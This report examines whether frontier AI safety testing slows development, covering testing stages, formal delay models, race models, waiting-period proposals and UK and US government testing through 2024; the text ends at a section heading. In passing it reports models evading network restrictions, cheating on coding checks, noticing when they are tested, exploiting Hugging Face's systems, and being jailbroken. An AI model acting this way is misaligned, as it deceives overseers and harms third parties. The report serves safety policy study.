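# Does Safety Testing Slow Frontier AI Development? The Evidence Since the Bletchley Summit

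## What is tested, and what it would mean for testing to slow development

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies that build these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run safety evaluations, which are structured measurements of a model's harm-related capabilities and tendencies. One evaluation might test whether a model can break into a computer network unaided, and another might test whether it misreports its own work. Governments joined in after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, where they and leading developers agreed to test models before release. By December 2025, twelve companies had published policies on testing for severe risks and acting on the results, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates models.

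People disagree about how much safety testing slows AI development. Some say it barely matters, because tests take days or weeks and development takes much longer. Others see queues, open-ended delays and ground lost to rivals. Much of the disagreement arises because people use "testing" and "slow" loosely. "Testing" often covers everything a company does about a risky model, and "slow" can refer to a late product launch or a late scientific advance.

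### One model from training to release

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a good example because the company published the dates. Like other models, it began with pretraining, the most computation-heavy stage, in which a model learns to predict text across a very large body of writing. Later training turns the model into an assistant. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, people or programs score the attempts, and training reinforces the behavior that scored well.

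Testing starts during training, on snapshots, the copies of a model that developers save along the way. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a survey of practice by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that some developers run automated tests that take little computing power throughout training and test more thoroughly only when scores jump. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, the public document describing the model's tests, reports that several hundred thousand training transcripts were reviewed while training continued. Reviewers found the model trying to get round network restrictions in about 0.05% of training episodes.

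The next stage is internal deployment, when a company's own staff use the model, including for research on the next model. Anthropic had usually given staff access to a snapshot as soon as the checks made during training looked good. With Mythos Preview, it first limited access to a small group for 24 hours while specialists ran about a dozen quick assessments in parallel. For instance, they replayed a week of real coding requests and tried to get the model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They found no reason to stop, and wide internal use began on 24 February 2026.

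The limited release followed six weeks later, on 7 April, after outside testers, including government bodies, had examined the model. Anthropic gave access only to partners that maintain important software, because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers by itself. Anthropic never made Mythos Preview its public product. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reported in June that the company had instead released a newer model of the same class, after what it described as months of work on safeguards, or measures that lower the risk from a model. The main safeguards were filters that detect requests related to cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic also released the same underlying model to a restricted group as Mythos 5, with some of the filters off (Anthropic, 2026).

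A safety test can delay sales if it comes just before public release, and research if it comes before internal deployment. Testing used to focus on public release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) criticised this because a test at that stage comes too late to catch theft of the weights, misuse by employees or misbehaviour during training. METR wanted companies, at a minimum, to test for dangerous capabilities before wide internal use. Practice has since moved that way. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next. Tests now come closer to the research than they did in 2023, so the old reassurance that they affect only the launch date is weaker.

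### Capability, behaviour and safeguards

A capability test measures what a model can do without safeguards. In a "capture the flag" exercise, which the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses widely, the model is scored on whether it finds a string of text hidden in a target computer system. Testers often run capability tests on a "helpful-only" version of the model, which has not been trained to refuse dangerous requests.

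Behavioural tests measure what a model tends to do, rather than what it is able to do. For example, Anthropic gives its models coding problems that have no honest solution and counts how often they cheat to pass the check. A weakness of these tests is that a model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Anthropic examined Mythos Preview's internal activity and found signs that the model considered whether it was being tested in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural tests, though it did not always write this down.

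A safeguard test measures whether a model's protections can be defeated. Before the release of Fable 5, people inside and outside Anthropic spent more than 1,000 hours trying to get past its filters, and none found a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for all kinds of blocked requests.

The same task can test both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. When Anthropic tested whether Claude Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself in July 2026, the helpful-only version fell well short, which is a capability result, and the finished model refused to try, which is a safeguard result. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, explain why neither result replaces the other. A capability test estimates the harm a model could do if someone removed its safeguards or stole its weights. A safeguard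 test gives only a lower bound on the harm from the protected model, because someone may always find a better attack. A model with dangerous capabilities and reliable refusals may therefore be fit to offer through a company's own servers but unfit to release for download.

How long these measurements take depends on the results. According to the Frontier Model Forum, comparing a new model with an older one on automated benchmarks takes days. Checking whether it has a specific skill that amateurs now lack and would need to make a weapon takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, and longer if the first findings look worrying. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives similar estimates of a few days for automated tests (one to two weeks with quality checks and reporting) and several weeks for full expert red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model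 or its safeguards fail. The institute plans to use the slower tests only when the quicker ones give it reason to. A model with unremarkable results therefore gets through quickly, while the most capable model, whose timing matters most to frontier development, takes longest.

### Measuring, responding and waiting for permission

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in August 2026 OpenAI ran internal evaluations on Astra, a model still in development, and concluded that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities. The testing produced only that finding. OpenAI's response, which was mostly engineering, was to tighten security around the model and pause internal work that did not meet the new standard. The rule behind this response is in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which requires adequate safeguards before deployment for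 a model with "High" capability, and during development too for one with "Critical" capability, whatever the plans for release. Such a rule is a release gate, meaning that the model may not move to its next stage until it has passed a test or someone has approved it.

If the same evaluations had found no problems, OpenAI would have done just as much testing but would not have paused anything because of them. Strictly speaking, only the measurement is testing. The response takes longer when the problem is larger, and the gate takes as long as its conditions require.

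A gate can hold a model until certain evidence is in, as OpenAI's does, or for a fixed period. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes a legal minimum wait before a company may use a new snapshot internally for anything beyond safety tests. The minimum would initially be 10 days and might later rise to 90, and it would apply even if the testers finished on the second day. annawang exempts training, partly because a ban would tempt developers to submit fewer snapshots. A measurement can also become a gate. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed that developers voluntarily submit models to a standards body up to 30 days before release, and that passing its assessment later become a condition of sale in the United States. Marcus welcomed the plan in *Demis Hassabis endorses preflight safety testing for AI*.

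A developer may withhold a model even when no safety requirement blocks its release. Anthropic stated that its own safety policy did not require it to withhold Mythos Preview from the public, but the company chose to do so after seeing the test results.

### Four meanings of "slow"

Most simply, slowing development means that the public gets a model later. The public waited about fifteen weeks for a model of Mythos Preview's class, from that model's first wide internal use to the launch of Fable 5. Not all of that time was delay, since Anthropic was also building the newer model.

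Slowness can also mean that the company's own researchers get the model later. For Mythos Preview this delay was 24 hours.

Slowing development can also mean that safety work takes staff and computing power away from capabilities research. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026), OpenAI put the overhead of its new monitoring at roughly 20% of the computing power spent on running the monitored models. This monitoring does divert resources, but it is a safeguard, and the figure doesn't measure the resources an evaluation requires.

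Last, "slow" can mean that the abilities of the best existing models, released or not, grow at a lower rate. Most people mean this when they ask whether testing slows AI progress, and it is the hardest of the four to observe.

A later public release doesn't necessarily lower that rate. Suppose a company finishes a model every six months and its researchers start using each one immediately. The company then begins holding every model back from the public for two months while a separate team builds safeguards. The public waits eight months for the next model, but later models again arrive every six months. Customers stay two months behind permanently, while research continues at the same pace. In project planning, the critical path is the chain of tasks that determines when a project finishes. The two months of safeguard work are on the critical path of the product launch but not of the next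 model.

Internal use widens the separation, because an unreleased model can speed up work on its successor. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports METR's November 2026 estimate that AI makes research and development inside Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast. The estimate concerns an internal model newer than the one on sale. AI Futures Notes' *Beware delaying public deployment* argues that holding back the public version while internal use continues may make things more dangerous, because it widens the gap between what a company has and what the world knows about.

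Delaying a release can still slow development. The company has to wait longer for revenue, which pays for computing power, and for users' reports of faults. The delay also affects other companies, which use public models in their own research and train new models on the outputs. AI Futures Notes counts this use by other companies as perhaps the biggest drawback of early release. A delay could therefore slow the followers more than the leader, which weakens the complaint that testing helps rivals catch up, at least where those rivals learn from the leader's products. A rival that already has a comparable model gains customers during the delay.

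### A weak claim, a strong claim and the case against

The claim that testing does not slow development has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that running evaluations adds little time. The strong form is that a full testing regime, including safeguards, retraining and gates, adds little time. The weak form can be true even if the strong form is false, but evidence for one is often used to support the other. For example, knowing that a benchmark runs in two days does not help us estimate how long a company will wait for a regulator.

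People who argue that testing slows development accept that an evaluation may take only days. They say the delay comes later, because a developer has to respond to a bad result, officials who see the result want a say, and a voluntary scheme usually turns into a licensing requirement. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by a former White House official, argues that this happened in the United States in June 2026. It reasons that the government would refuse every request for release because nobody knew what standard a model had to meet. An open-ended wait is worse for a developer than a long one with a known end, because nobody can plan around it, and a few weeks matter more in a field where the leaders are only a few months ahead. OpenAI says that the requirements it set for itself slow its releases, and in August it wrote of "great cost and delays to frontier research".

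A record of tests that finish well within the interval between one model and the next, while other work continues, would support the weak claim. Evidence against it would include a finished snapshot sitting idle until testers report, or research jobs losing computing time to evaluations. Mythos Preview's 24 hours of restricted use is a clear but very small case of idling. But Anthropic concedes that testing in that period missed the most worrying behaviours, which were found only during monitored internal use afterwards. Quick tests are poor evidence for the weak claim if an adequate test would have taken a month.

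The strong claim needs more evidence. It would gain support if companies under strict gates kept putting new models into internal use as often as before, and if the trend in capabilities did not change after testing began. It would lose support each time a test or gate held up research, or a developer outside the regime took the lead as a result. The causes of a delay are hard to separate. OpenAI's August delays followed both the Astra evaluations and a July incident in which its models had exploited the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident would have forced much of the same security work even without the evaluations. Some of the time spent responding to test results would also have been needed later anyway, because a fault that testers miss may need fixing after release, when the work is harder.

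Trend data can also mislead. Outsiders mostly measure models that the public can use, so if every developer began holding its models back for two months, the data would show a one-time delay followed by the earlier rate of progress, even if research had never paused. And if something else, such as AI's own help with research, were speeding up the field at the same time, a testing regime that did slow development might not visibly change the trend.

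## What formal models say about testing and speed

Formal models avoid the difficulties of trend data by calculating the delay from assumptions about how long each task takes and which tasks must wait for others. The result is only as reliable as those assumptions, but modelling shows which quantities affect the delay.

### The delay to one release

Suppose a finished model needs T days of testing before release, including any time in a queue. Other release work, such as preparing servers and writing documentation, takes S days and can go on at the same time. Testing by itself then delays the release only by the number of days that T exceeds S. There is also a chance, p, that a test finds a fault the developer must repair before release. F is the part of the repair time that cannot overlap with other work. On average:

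expected delay = max(0, T − S) + p × F

The term max(0, T − S) equals T − S when testing takes longer than the other work, and zero when it doesn't.

If the other work takes 30 days, for example, 14 or 30 days of testing cause no delay, while 90 days cause a 60-day delay. A one-in-ten chance of a 60-day repair adds 6 days to the average delay in each case.

Two published figures are close to the break-even point in this example. According to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives at least 20 business days, or four weeks, as appropriate for most serious risks. METR got access to OpenAI's GPT-5 four weeks before its release in August 2025. Four weeks of testing would cause no delay if the other work took 30 days, but would delay the release by 18 days if it took 10. Outsiders rarely know how long the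 other work takes (S), and that time may be shrinking as AI takes over more of the engineering, in which case the same tests would cause more delay.

Repairs add 6 days on average, but nine releases in ten lose nothing and the tenth loses two months. Uncertainty about T also adds delay. Suppose the other work takes 30 days, and testing takes 14 days half the time and 46 days the other half. Testing also averages 30 days, but the expected delay is 8 days, because a release that clears testing early still has to wait for the other work. An unpredictable queue therefore delays releases more than a predictable one of the same average length, and it is also harder to plan around.

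People who say that testing causes no delay usually have in mind a T that is smaller than S. Critics tend to have in mind a long queue, which makes T large, or a long repair, which makes F large. Developers can reduce F by testing snapshots during training, because repairs can then begin while other work remains. METR has also asked for better forecasts of a model's capabilities before training starts, which would reduce F by letting developers build safeguards in advance.

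### A wait before internal use

Research depends less on the release date than on the date when a company's own researchers get the new model. Suppose a company finishes a new generation of models every G days, and a rule makes its researchers wait w days before they use each one. If they can do nothing useful in the meantime, each generation takes G + w days instead of G, and the pace of development falls by

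w / (G + w)

With an illustrative G of 120 days, waits of 14, 60 and 90 days cut the pace by about 10%, 33% and 43%.

These are upper bounds, because research continues during the wait. Researchers still have the previous model and can run experiments, write code and prepare the next training run. If they work at a fraction r of the speed that the new model would allow, they lose only (1 − r) × w days of progress, which replaces w in the formula. The right-hand column below assumes an r of 80%, also as an illustration.

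| Wait before internal use | Fall in pace if research stops | Fall in pace if research continues at 80% speed |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 10% | 2% |
| 60 days | 33% | 9% |
| 90 days | 43% | 13% |

METR's estimate that AI makes research and development at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast gives some idea of how loose the upper bounds are. If a rule barred researchers from using any AI during the wait, they would still work at 1/1.9, or 53%, of their usual speed, and a 60-day wait would cut the pace by about 19% rather than 33%. The gap between the two figures narrows as AI does more of the research. If the newest model did all of the research and its predecessors could do none of it, research would stop during the wait, as the upper bounds assume.

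Two analyses from December 2026 used a more detailed model, built by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, that simulates how AI speeds up AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, projected that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay them by about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, a later milestone, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days.

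The delays to the later milestones are longer than the wait itself because the rule applies to one model after another, and slower research produces the next model later. They are still far smaller than the upper bound implies. If the pace fell by a third throughout, 18 months of development would take 27 months, a delay of nine months, whereas Gould and Bostock's figure is about four. The comparison is rough because the calculations start from different points, but it is consistent with Gould and Bostock's explanation that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind.

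Their agreement with Lifland isn't independent evidence, because both used the same simulation. Lifland's figures are the middle of a wide range. They depend on the rule starting in January 2027 and covering every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls a generous assumption. If the rule covered only major new models, the delay would be shorter.

The same simulation shows that a delay matters little when it doesn't hold up other research. Lifland estimated that postponing one pretraining run by six weeks while other research continued would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland suspects this estimate is slightly too low.

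### Safety research as a use of computing power

Safety work can also slow capability research by using chips that research could have used. Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled this competition in two papers dated November 2026. Both cover one AI company from when AI fully automates software engineering until AI outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. Safety research includes testing models, working to give them the intended goals, and studying what happens inside them.

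In Gan's main scenario, a company moving at full speed gives 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research, and reaches the end in 18 months. Total computing power doubles every six months. Research speed grows with the square root of the computing power used for research, so quadrupling that power doubles the speed. Better models speed up research further.

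In both papers, the risk is an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Part of this risk grows with each month that a model of a given ability is in use, and part comes with each increase in ability, however slow the increase. Slowing down therefore doesn't improve safety by itself, because it adds months of exposure and leaves the risk from each increase unchanged. Extra time helps only if safety research uses it to produce knowledge that reduces the risk from every later model.

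Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly risk of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling of about 1% and that no level of capability will arrive more than 12 months late. Without protection, the final model's risk would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety knowledge has to halve the danger nearly six times. In Gan's scenario, each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power goes to safety research, or about 17 months in total. The company has 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. The regulator can keep both promises only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as assumed, and the true requirement is higher because development also needs some of the computing power.

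Gan's proposed schedule puts all computing power into safety research first and then follows the full-speed development path. After a year the company has four times as much computing power, so it can follow that path with one eighth of the total instead of half, and use the rest for safety. This schedule works as long as safety research is at least about 21% more productive than the minimum that any schedule would need. At that productivity, the chance of catastrophe is 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of service, including all of the value from the first two years. If safety research is as productive as the main scenario assumes, 7.5 months of learning are enough and customers lose 4.1%.

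*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) examines whether computing power for safety research should come from serving customers or from capability research. In its model, taking it from customers doesn't change when any capability arrives, while taking it from capability research slows that research by less than the size of the cut. Halving capability research's share, for example, leaves it with about 71% of its speed. Moving five percentage points of the company's computing power from capability research to safety would double the safety share and slow capability research by about 5%.

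Gan then capped customers' loss at 11.5% of the services they would otherwise receive during the period. When customers supplied the extra computing power and the company used more of it early, the chance of catastrophe fell from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% in a scenario with lower initial risk. In both cases the cumulative hazard, which is the risk at each moment summed over the period, roughly halved. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well improved the result by less than one percentage point.

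In Gan's model, a company could therefore do far more safety work without delaying its research, by taking the extra computing power from customers. This is the better choice if customers could use most of the computing power that capability research frees up at the end. If they couldn't, or if research already takes a very large share, customers lose less if research is slowed to achieve the same gain in safety. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. On those figures, slowing research is the better choice in Gan's model.

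The numbers come from the AI Futures Project's judgments about risk, since nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research removes. A more important limit for the question of testing is that neither paper models the information a test produces. Testing uses chips and adds to a general stock of knowledge, but no model can fail a test and be delayed as a result. The risk ceiling requires assessors to know how dangerous the company's work is each month, and the model allows no time for them to find out. Gan does compare a regulator who knows how safety research works with one who must commit to a fixed rule beforehand, and the second does only slightly worse unless safety work also advances capabilities. But this knowledge concerns a whole field of research, while a safety evaluation is mostly about one model.

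### Races and the "alignment tax"

Gan represents rivals as a fixed deadline, whereas race models let them make decisions. Race models give the most pessimistic view of testing. They rely on an idea often called the alignment tax, which *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) defines as the progress a developer loses by investing in safety testing. If being second is bad enough, no developer wants to give up that progress.

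*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, is an early model of a race between several teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team can improve its chance of winning by skimping on safety. Adding more teams or making them more hostile to one another can increase the danger. More information about the teams' capabilities also increases it, because a leader who knows that a rival is close has a stronger reason to cut corners. The model does not include tests of whether an AI is safe. If the model is right, published capability scores could encourage a race even while safety tests restrain it.

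Tan's own model has two players deciding when to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do all human cognitive tasks. The winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe would hurt both players equally. In a simplified version, let V be the winner's prize, q the probability of catastrophe and D its cost to each player. The player who deploys first expects V − qD, and the other expects −qD, because it wins no prize but faces the same catastrophe. The difference is V, however large D is, so the size of the catastrophe doesn't affect the decision to race. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the range of conditions in which players deploy even though they expect to lose by it. This region grows as D grows.

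The cancellation works only if q is the same for both players. If testing let one developer find faults and lower the risk of its own model, the two qD terms would differ and the size of the disaster would matter again. Tan treats testing as a burden, so the argument can't be used to measure how much a developer gains from what a test reveals. Timing also matters. In a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which Tan discusses, players choose before the race begins, and cooperation is stable if the harm from an AI with the wrong goals exceeds the advantage of moving first.

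Tan also predicts that smaller disasters will not deter the racers, but the events of 2026 are some evidence against this. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading racers, gave the July incident at Hugging Face as one of two reasons for slowing down. Amodei is not proposing to leave the race, though, and wants democratic countries to stay ahead while they slow down.

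Fudenberg and Koh's 2026 model, as Gan describes it, is about pacing in a race against a safety threshold that is fixed in advance. Testing could matter a great deal in such a race if it showed developers how far they were from the threshold, but including a fixed threshold in a model isn't enough to represent that benefit.

A few models do treat learning as the main issue, and they disagree about speed. Gan summarises several of them. In Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), society learns about a technology's dangers as time passes, and adoption should be gradual. Gans (2025) assumes that people learn by using the technology, which generally favours faster adoption. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) allow a firm to learn in both ways and derive a speed limit that adapts to what the firm learns. Their model is probably the closest match to safety testing, since some faults appear in testing and others only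 after people start using a model. For example, Anthropic found the most worrying behaviours of Mythos Preview through monitored use, after 24 hours of tests had missed them.

### Waiting periods that are meant to slow development

Several proposals from 2026 make delay part of the purpose of testing, which is usually defended on the grounds that it need not take long. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested that a significantly more capable model should not be used to improve future models for perhaps 60 to 90 days after it is ready, and that a qualified agency should be able to extend the period. Amodei compared the wait to a control rod, which limits the reaction in a nuclear reactor. The time would be spent on making models safe. Amodei had argued in the earlier essay that an extra year or two of this work before models reach critical capabilities could greatly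 reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The legal minimum wait that annawang proposed, initially 10 days, comes closest to a testing rule. The developer would send an auditor a hash, a short fingerprint of a snapshot's exact weights, and the wait would begin when the auditor received it. The proposal allows for a longer wait in future because some faults take time to appear, such as those involving many copies of a model working together or tasks that last for days. An auditor could release one snapshot early in an emergency, for instance if the developer needed it to counter a harmful model already at large. The rule would not apply to models below a set level of capability.

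annawang gives a further reason for letting training continue during the wait, besides the temptation to submit fewer snapshots. Blocking training would create an "algorithmic overhang", in which better methods pile up unused and capabilities later jump.

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* describes a rule with a longer delay and no testing requirement. Companies could use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least, say, nine months earlier. The serial formula suits a wait this long badly. With a G of 120 days, it would put the fall in pace at nearly 70%, but that treats researchers as idle for nine months when they could use older models. The actual effect depends on how much worse those models are, so the rule has a strong effect only if AI improves quickly. The AI Futures Project counts this as an advantage, because people who doubt that AI will rapidly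 improve itself should expect the rule to slow development very little.

Such a rule would also delay the moment when a model becomes able to sabotage AI research or pass its own goals on to its successor. The public might get a new model before the company's researchers could use it, the reverse of the usual order. Brinton, in *If it's not safe for the public*, would let companies use only publicly released models for internal research. AI Futures Notes also favours public release first for models that can do all or nearly all AI research. Under Brinton's rule, a test that delays a model's public release would delay its use in internal research by just as long.

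One objection to the shorter waits is that they achieve too little. Gould and Bostock point out that about four months is well short of the year or two that Amodei wanted. Lifland supports waiting periods but would make them longer, and thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The main alternative is a limit on computing power for capability research. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026), Lifland and a co-author judged such a limit about as good as a lag or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. The limit slows research immediately, while a lag has most of its effect later, when models contribute more to research.

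A wait of a fixed number of days is harder to enforce than it sounds. An auditor can check when a developer filed a hash, but also has to know what the company does with the model afterwards. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that exempts safety and security work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company decides which research counts as safety work. Even an honest company would find it difficult to separate safety research from capabilities research, since research on making models follow instructions can also make them more capable. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to recognise AI research by inspecting what models do, and would drop the exemptions if companies abused them.

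A fixed wait also ignores test results, so it delays a harmless model as long as a dangerous one. It ends without any assurance that the model is safe, unless a separate rule requires one. Basing the wait on assessed risk would fix this, and the AI Futures Project's ideal is a risk limit enforced by independent assessors. But assessors have to use judgment, companies would press them for lenient estimates, and a hostile government could use the process against a company it disliked. A fixed wait is crude but hard to manipulate in these ways. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, are unsure that deliberate slowing is worth it at all, partly because governments may regulate badly. They would first specify when automated research becomes dangerous, and encourage companies to move resources away from the riskiest work only past that point.

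The remaining objection is that another country, in practice China, would catch up. The AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, so the four-month delay that Gould and Bostock attribute to a 60-day wait would use up between half and all of it if Chinese developers kept their present pace. But they might slow down too, because they learn from American models and methods. The AI Futures Project estimates that they would need about a year to catch up even if American progress stopped. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly estimates that China is six to seven months behind now and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American work so closely. On those figures, the United States could wait 60 or 90 days without China catching up. It is less certain that its government would ever feel able to. For *Why the US May Never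 Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer.

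## What government testers were given, 2023 to 2026

Formal models take the length of a test as given, but companies mostly set the length under the government testing schemes that began in 2023, because taking part was voluntary in both Britain and the United States. The record therefore shows how much time companies were willing to give testers, which may be less than the tests needed.

### The text of the Bletchley agreement

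The main text of the agreement is *Safety Testing* (2023), a short statement that the UK government issued as chair of the summit on 2 November. It names eleven governments, counting the European Union as one, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. They "recognised the importance" of working together to test the next generation of models, and acknowledged that new models need rigorous risk assessment before and after deployment. Developers are responsible for devising and running safety tests, and governments are to see that frontier models "developed within their countries" undergo outside evaluation.

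That last phrase weakened Britain's position, because most frontier developers were American. The statement leaves each government responsible for protecting its own citizens from models used in its country, but gives no government a right to examine another country's models before release. It also sets no time limit for tests and no requirements for how a company must respond to a bad result. On paper, the parties agreed to test models together but did not make release conditional on the results.

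Officials described a stronger commitment than the written statement did. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), Sunak announced a "landmark agreement" to work together on testing new models before release. Six days later Matt Clifford, who had represented Sunak in preparing the summit, told MPs that nine companies (counting Google and Google DeepMind as one) had agreed to tests for the most extreme risks before they released their next models (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)*, 2023, transcript). Asked whether the companies had promised full access, Clifford replied that the statement committed them to access "consistent with pre-deployment testing", although the statement does not contain the word "access". He also said that the agreement was not binding and that companies could in theory walk away from it the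 next day.

Three of the companies had made an earlier promise that did mention access. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) reports that Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May 2023 and got each to agree to let Britain test models before release. In June Sunak announced that the companies would give "early or priority access", and officials had to work out what this meant. Officials asked for the models' weights, were refused, and settled for testing through a chat interface on the companies' computers. The companies agreed not to log the tests, because some researchers worried that a company that could see the tests might adjust its model to pass. The testers agreed not to type in classified information. They asked about harmless viruses instead of dangerous ones, reasoning that a model able to design advanced experiments with harmless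 viruses could do the same with dangerous ones.

### The dispute over early access

The agreement left gaps, and in February 2024 the Financial Times reported that companies wanted to know how long the British tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault. According to Gale's summary of the report, *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (2024), people close to the companies noted that no law obliged them to change or delay a product because of a test, and urged the institute to work faster. A government spokesperson replied that Britain would expect companies to act on any risks "ahead of launching". This is some of the better early evidence for the critics of testing, because companies would have had little reason to ask for faster tests if slow ones did them no harm. But the sources were anonymous, and they described a worry about delay rather than an actual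 delay.

Two months later Politico reported that most leading companies had given no early access. According to a newsletter summary by the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told Politico that companies could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction and that Meta dealt mainly with the American institute. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called testing before deployment a nice idea that was very difficult to implement.

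According to second-hand accounts, people at the institute and at one of the companies privately called Politico's report wrong. They said DeepMind was not the only company sharing models, but they could not discuss unreleased ones. In UK AISI's *Fourth progress report*, from May 2024, the institute's chair wrote that the institute had tested a frontier model before deployment and had seen "real engagement" from the leading companies. The model was probably Google's Gemini Ultra, which TIME later named as one of at least three models the institute had tested before launch by January 2025. One acknowledged test in six months fits Politico's account better than the denials, though the institute may have run others without disclosing them.

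A committee of MPs tried unsuccessfully to find out whether any developer had refused access. It asked the government to name any that had and to explain why, according to Computer Weekly's *Next UK government must be prepared to legislate on AI, say MPs*. The department responsible did not answer Computer Weekly's own questions on the subject. The government later told the committee that it was still working on access agreements with developers, according to a summary by the law firm Wiggin.

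The Bletchley statement contains no promise to hand over unreleased models, so Meta, which was not at the May 2023 meeting, broke no written term. The case that OpenAI and Anthropic broke a promise is stronger because they had promised "early or priority access", but those words set no deadline. The companies also seem not to have publicly corrected officials' stronger version of the promise. Testing could delay a release only if the company consented, so a company could launch on its chosen date even if the institute had not finished its tests or had never started them.

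### The joint tests of late 2024

Anthropic was cooperating by mid-2024. It wrote in its documentation for the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet that the British institute had tested a near-final version and shared the results with the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI). A forum post, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, inferred that this access was shallow because Anthropic would have mentioned deeper access. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

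Later that year the two institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. They shared their findings with each company before release, then published detailed results four weeks after Sonnet launched on 22 October and 13 days after o1 launched on 5 December. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) mentions the government tests but leaves out the results.

The institutes tested Sonnet in four areas: biology, cybersecurity, software and AI development, and safeguards. They used question sets, usually graded by another model, and tasks that Sonnet did on its own with software tools. Scientific experts also probed the model, and specialists tried to get past its refusals. The tests of o1 covered the same areas except safeguards, with help from American security and health agencies. The table compares each model's score with the best score among the earlier models that the institutes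 ran for reference.

| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best reference model | o1 | Best reference model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cybersecurity challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: "apprentice" cybersecurity tasks solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving another AI model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering tasks solved | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
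| UK: general reasoning tasks solved | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Most of the scores were close to those of existing models, and the institutes warned that small differences could be noise. The safeguard results were worse. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that most of the publicly known jailbreaks the US testers tried worked, and that the UK testers could routinely defeat the version of the safeguards they had. Anthropic had these findings before it released the model. They did not block the release, because the scheme required only measurement. Other companies' models had the same weakness, and the institutes wrote that their results could not by themselves determine the model's risk.

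Neither institute disclosed how many days of access it had. Both reports mention only "a limited period of pre-deployment access", and both call the findings preliminary because more time and resources could have broadened them. The version of o1 that the testers received also had trouble using software tools and formatting its answers. US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that staff adjusted their prompts and added ways for the model to recover from errors, and that a version with better tool use might have scored higher. The testers therefore spent some of their limited time working around these problems, and the scores may understate the capabilities of the model that customers received.

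The institutes' reports mention no change to either release date. The companies' planned dates are not public, so outsiders would not have noticed a delay of a few days, though news of a delay of months would probably have leaked.

### Wider access, still by consent

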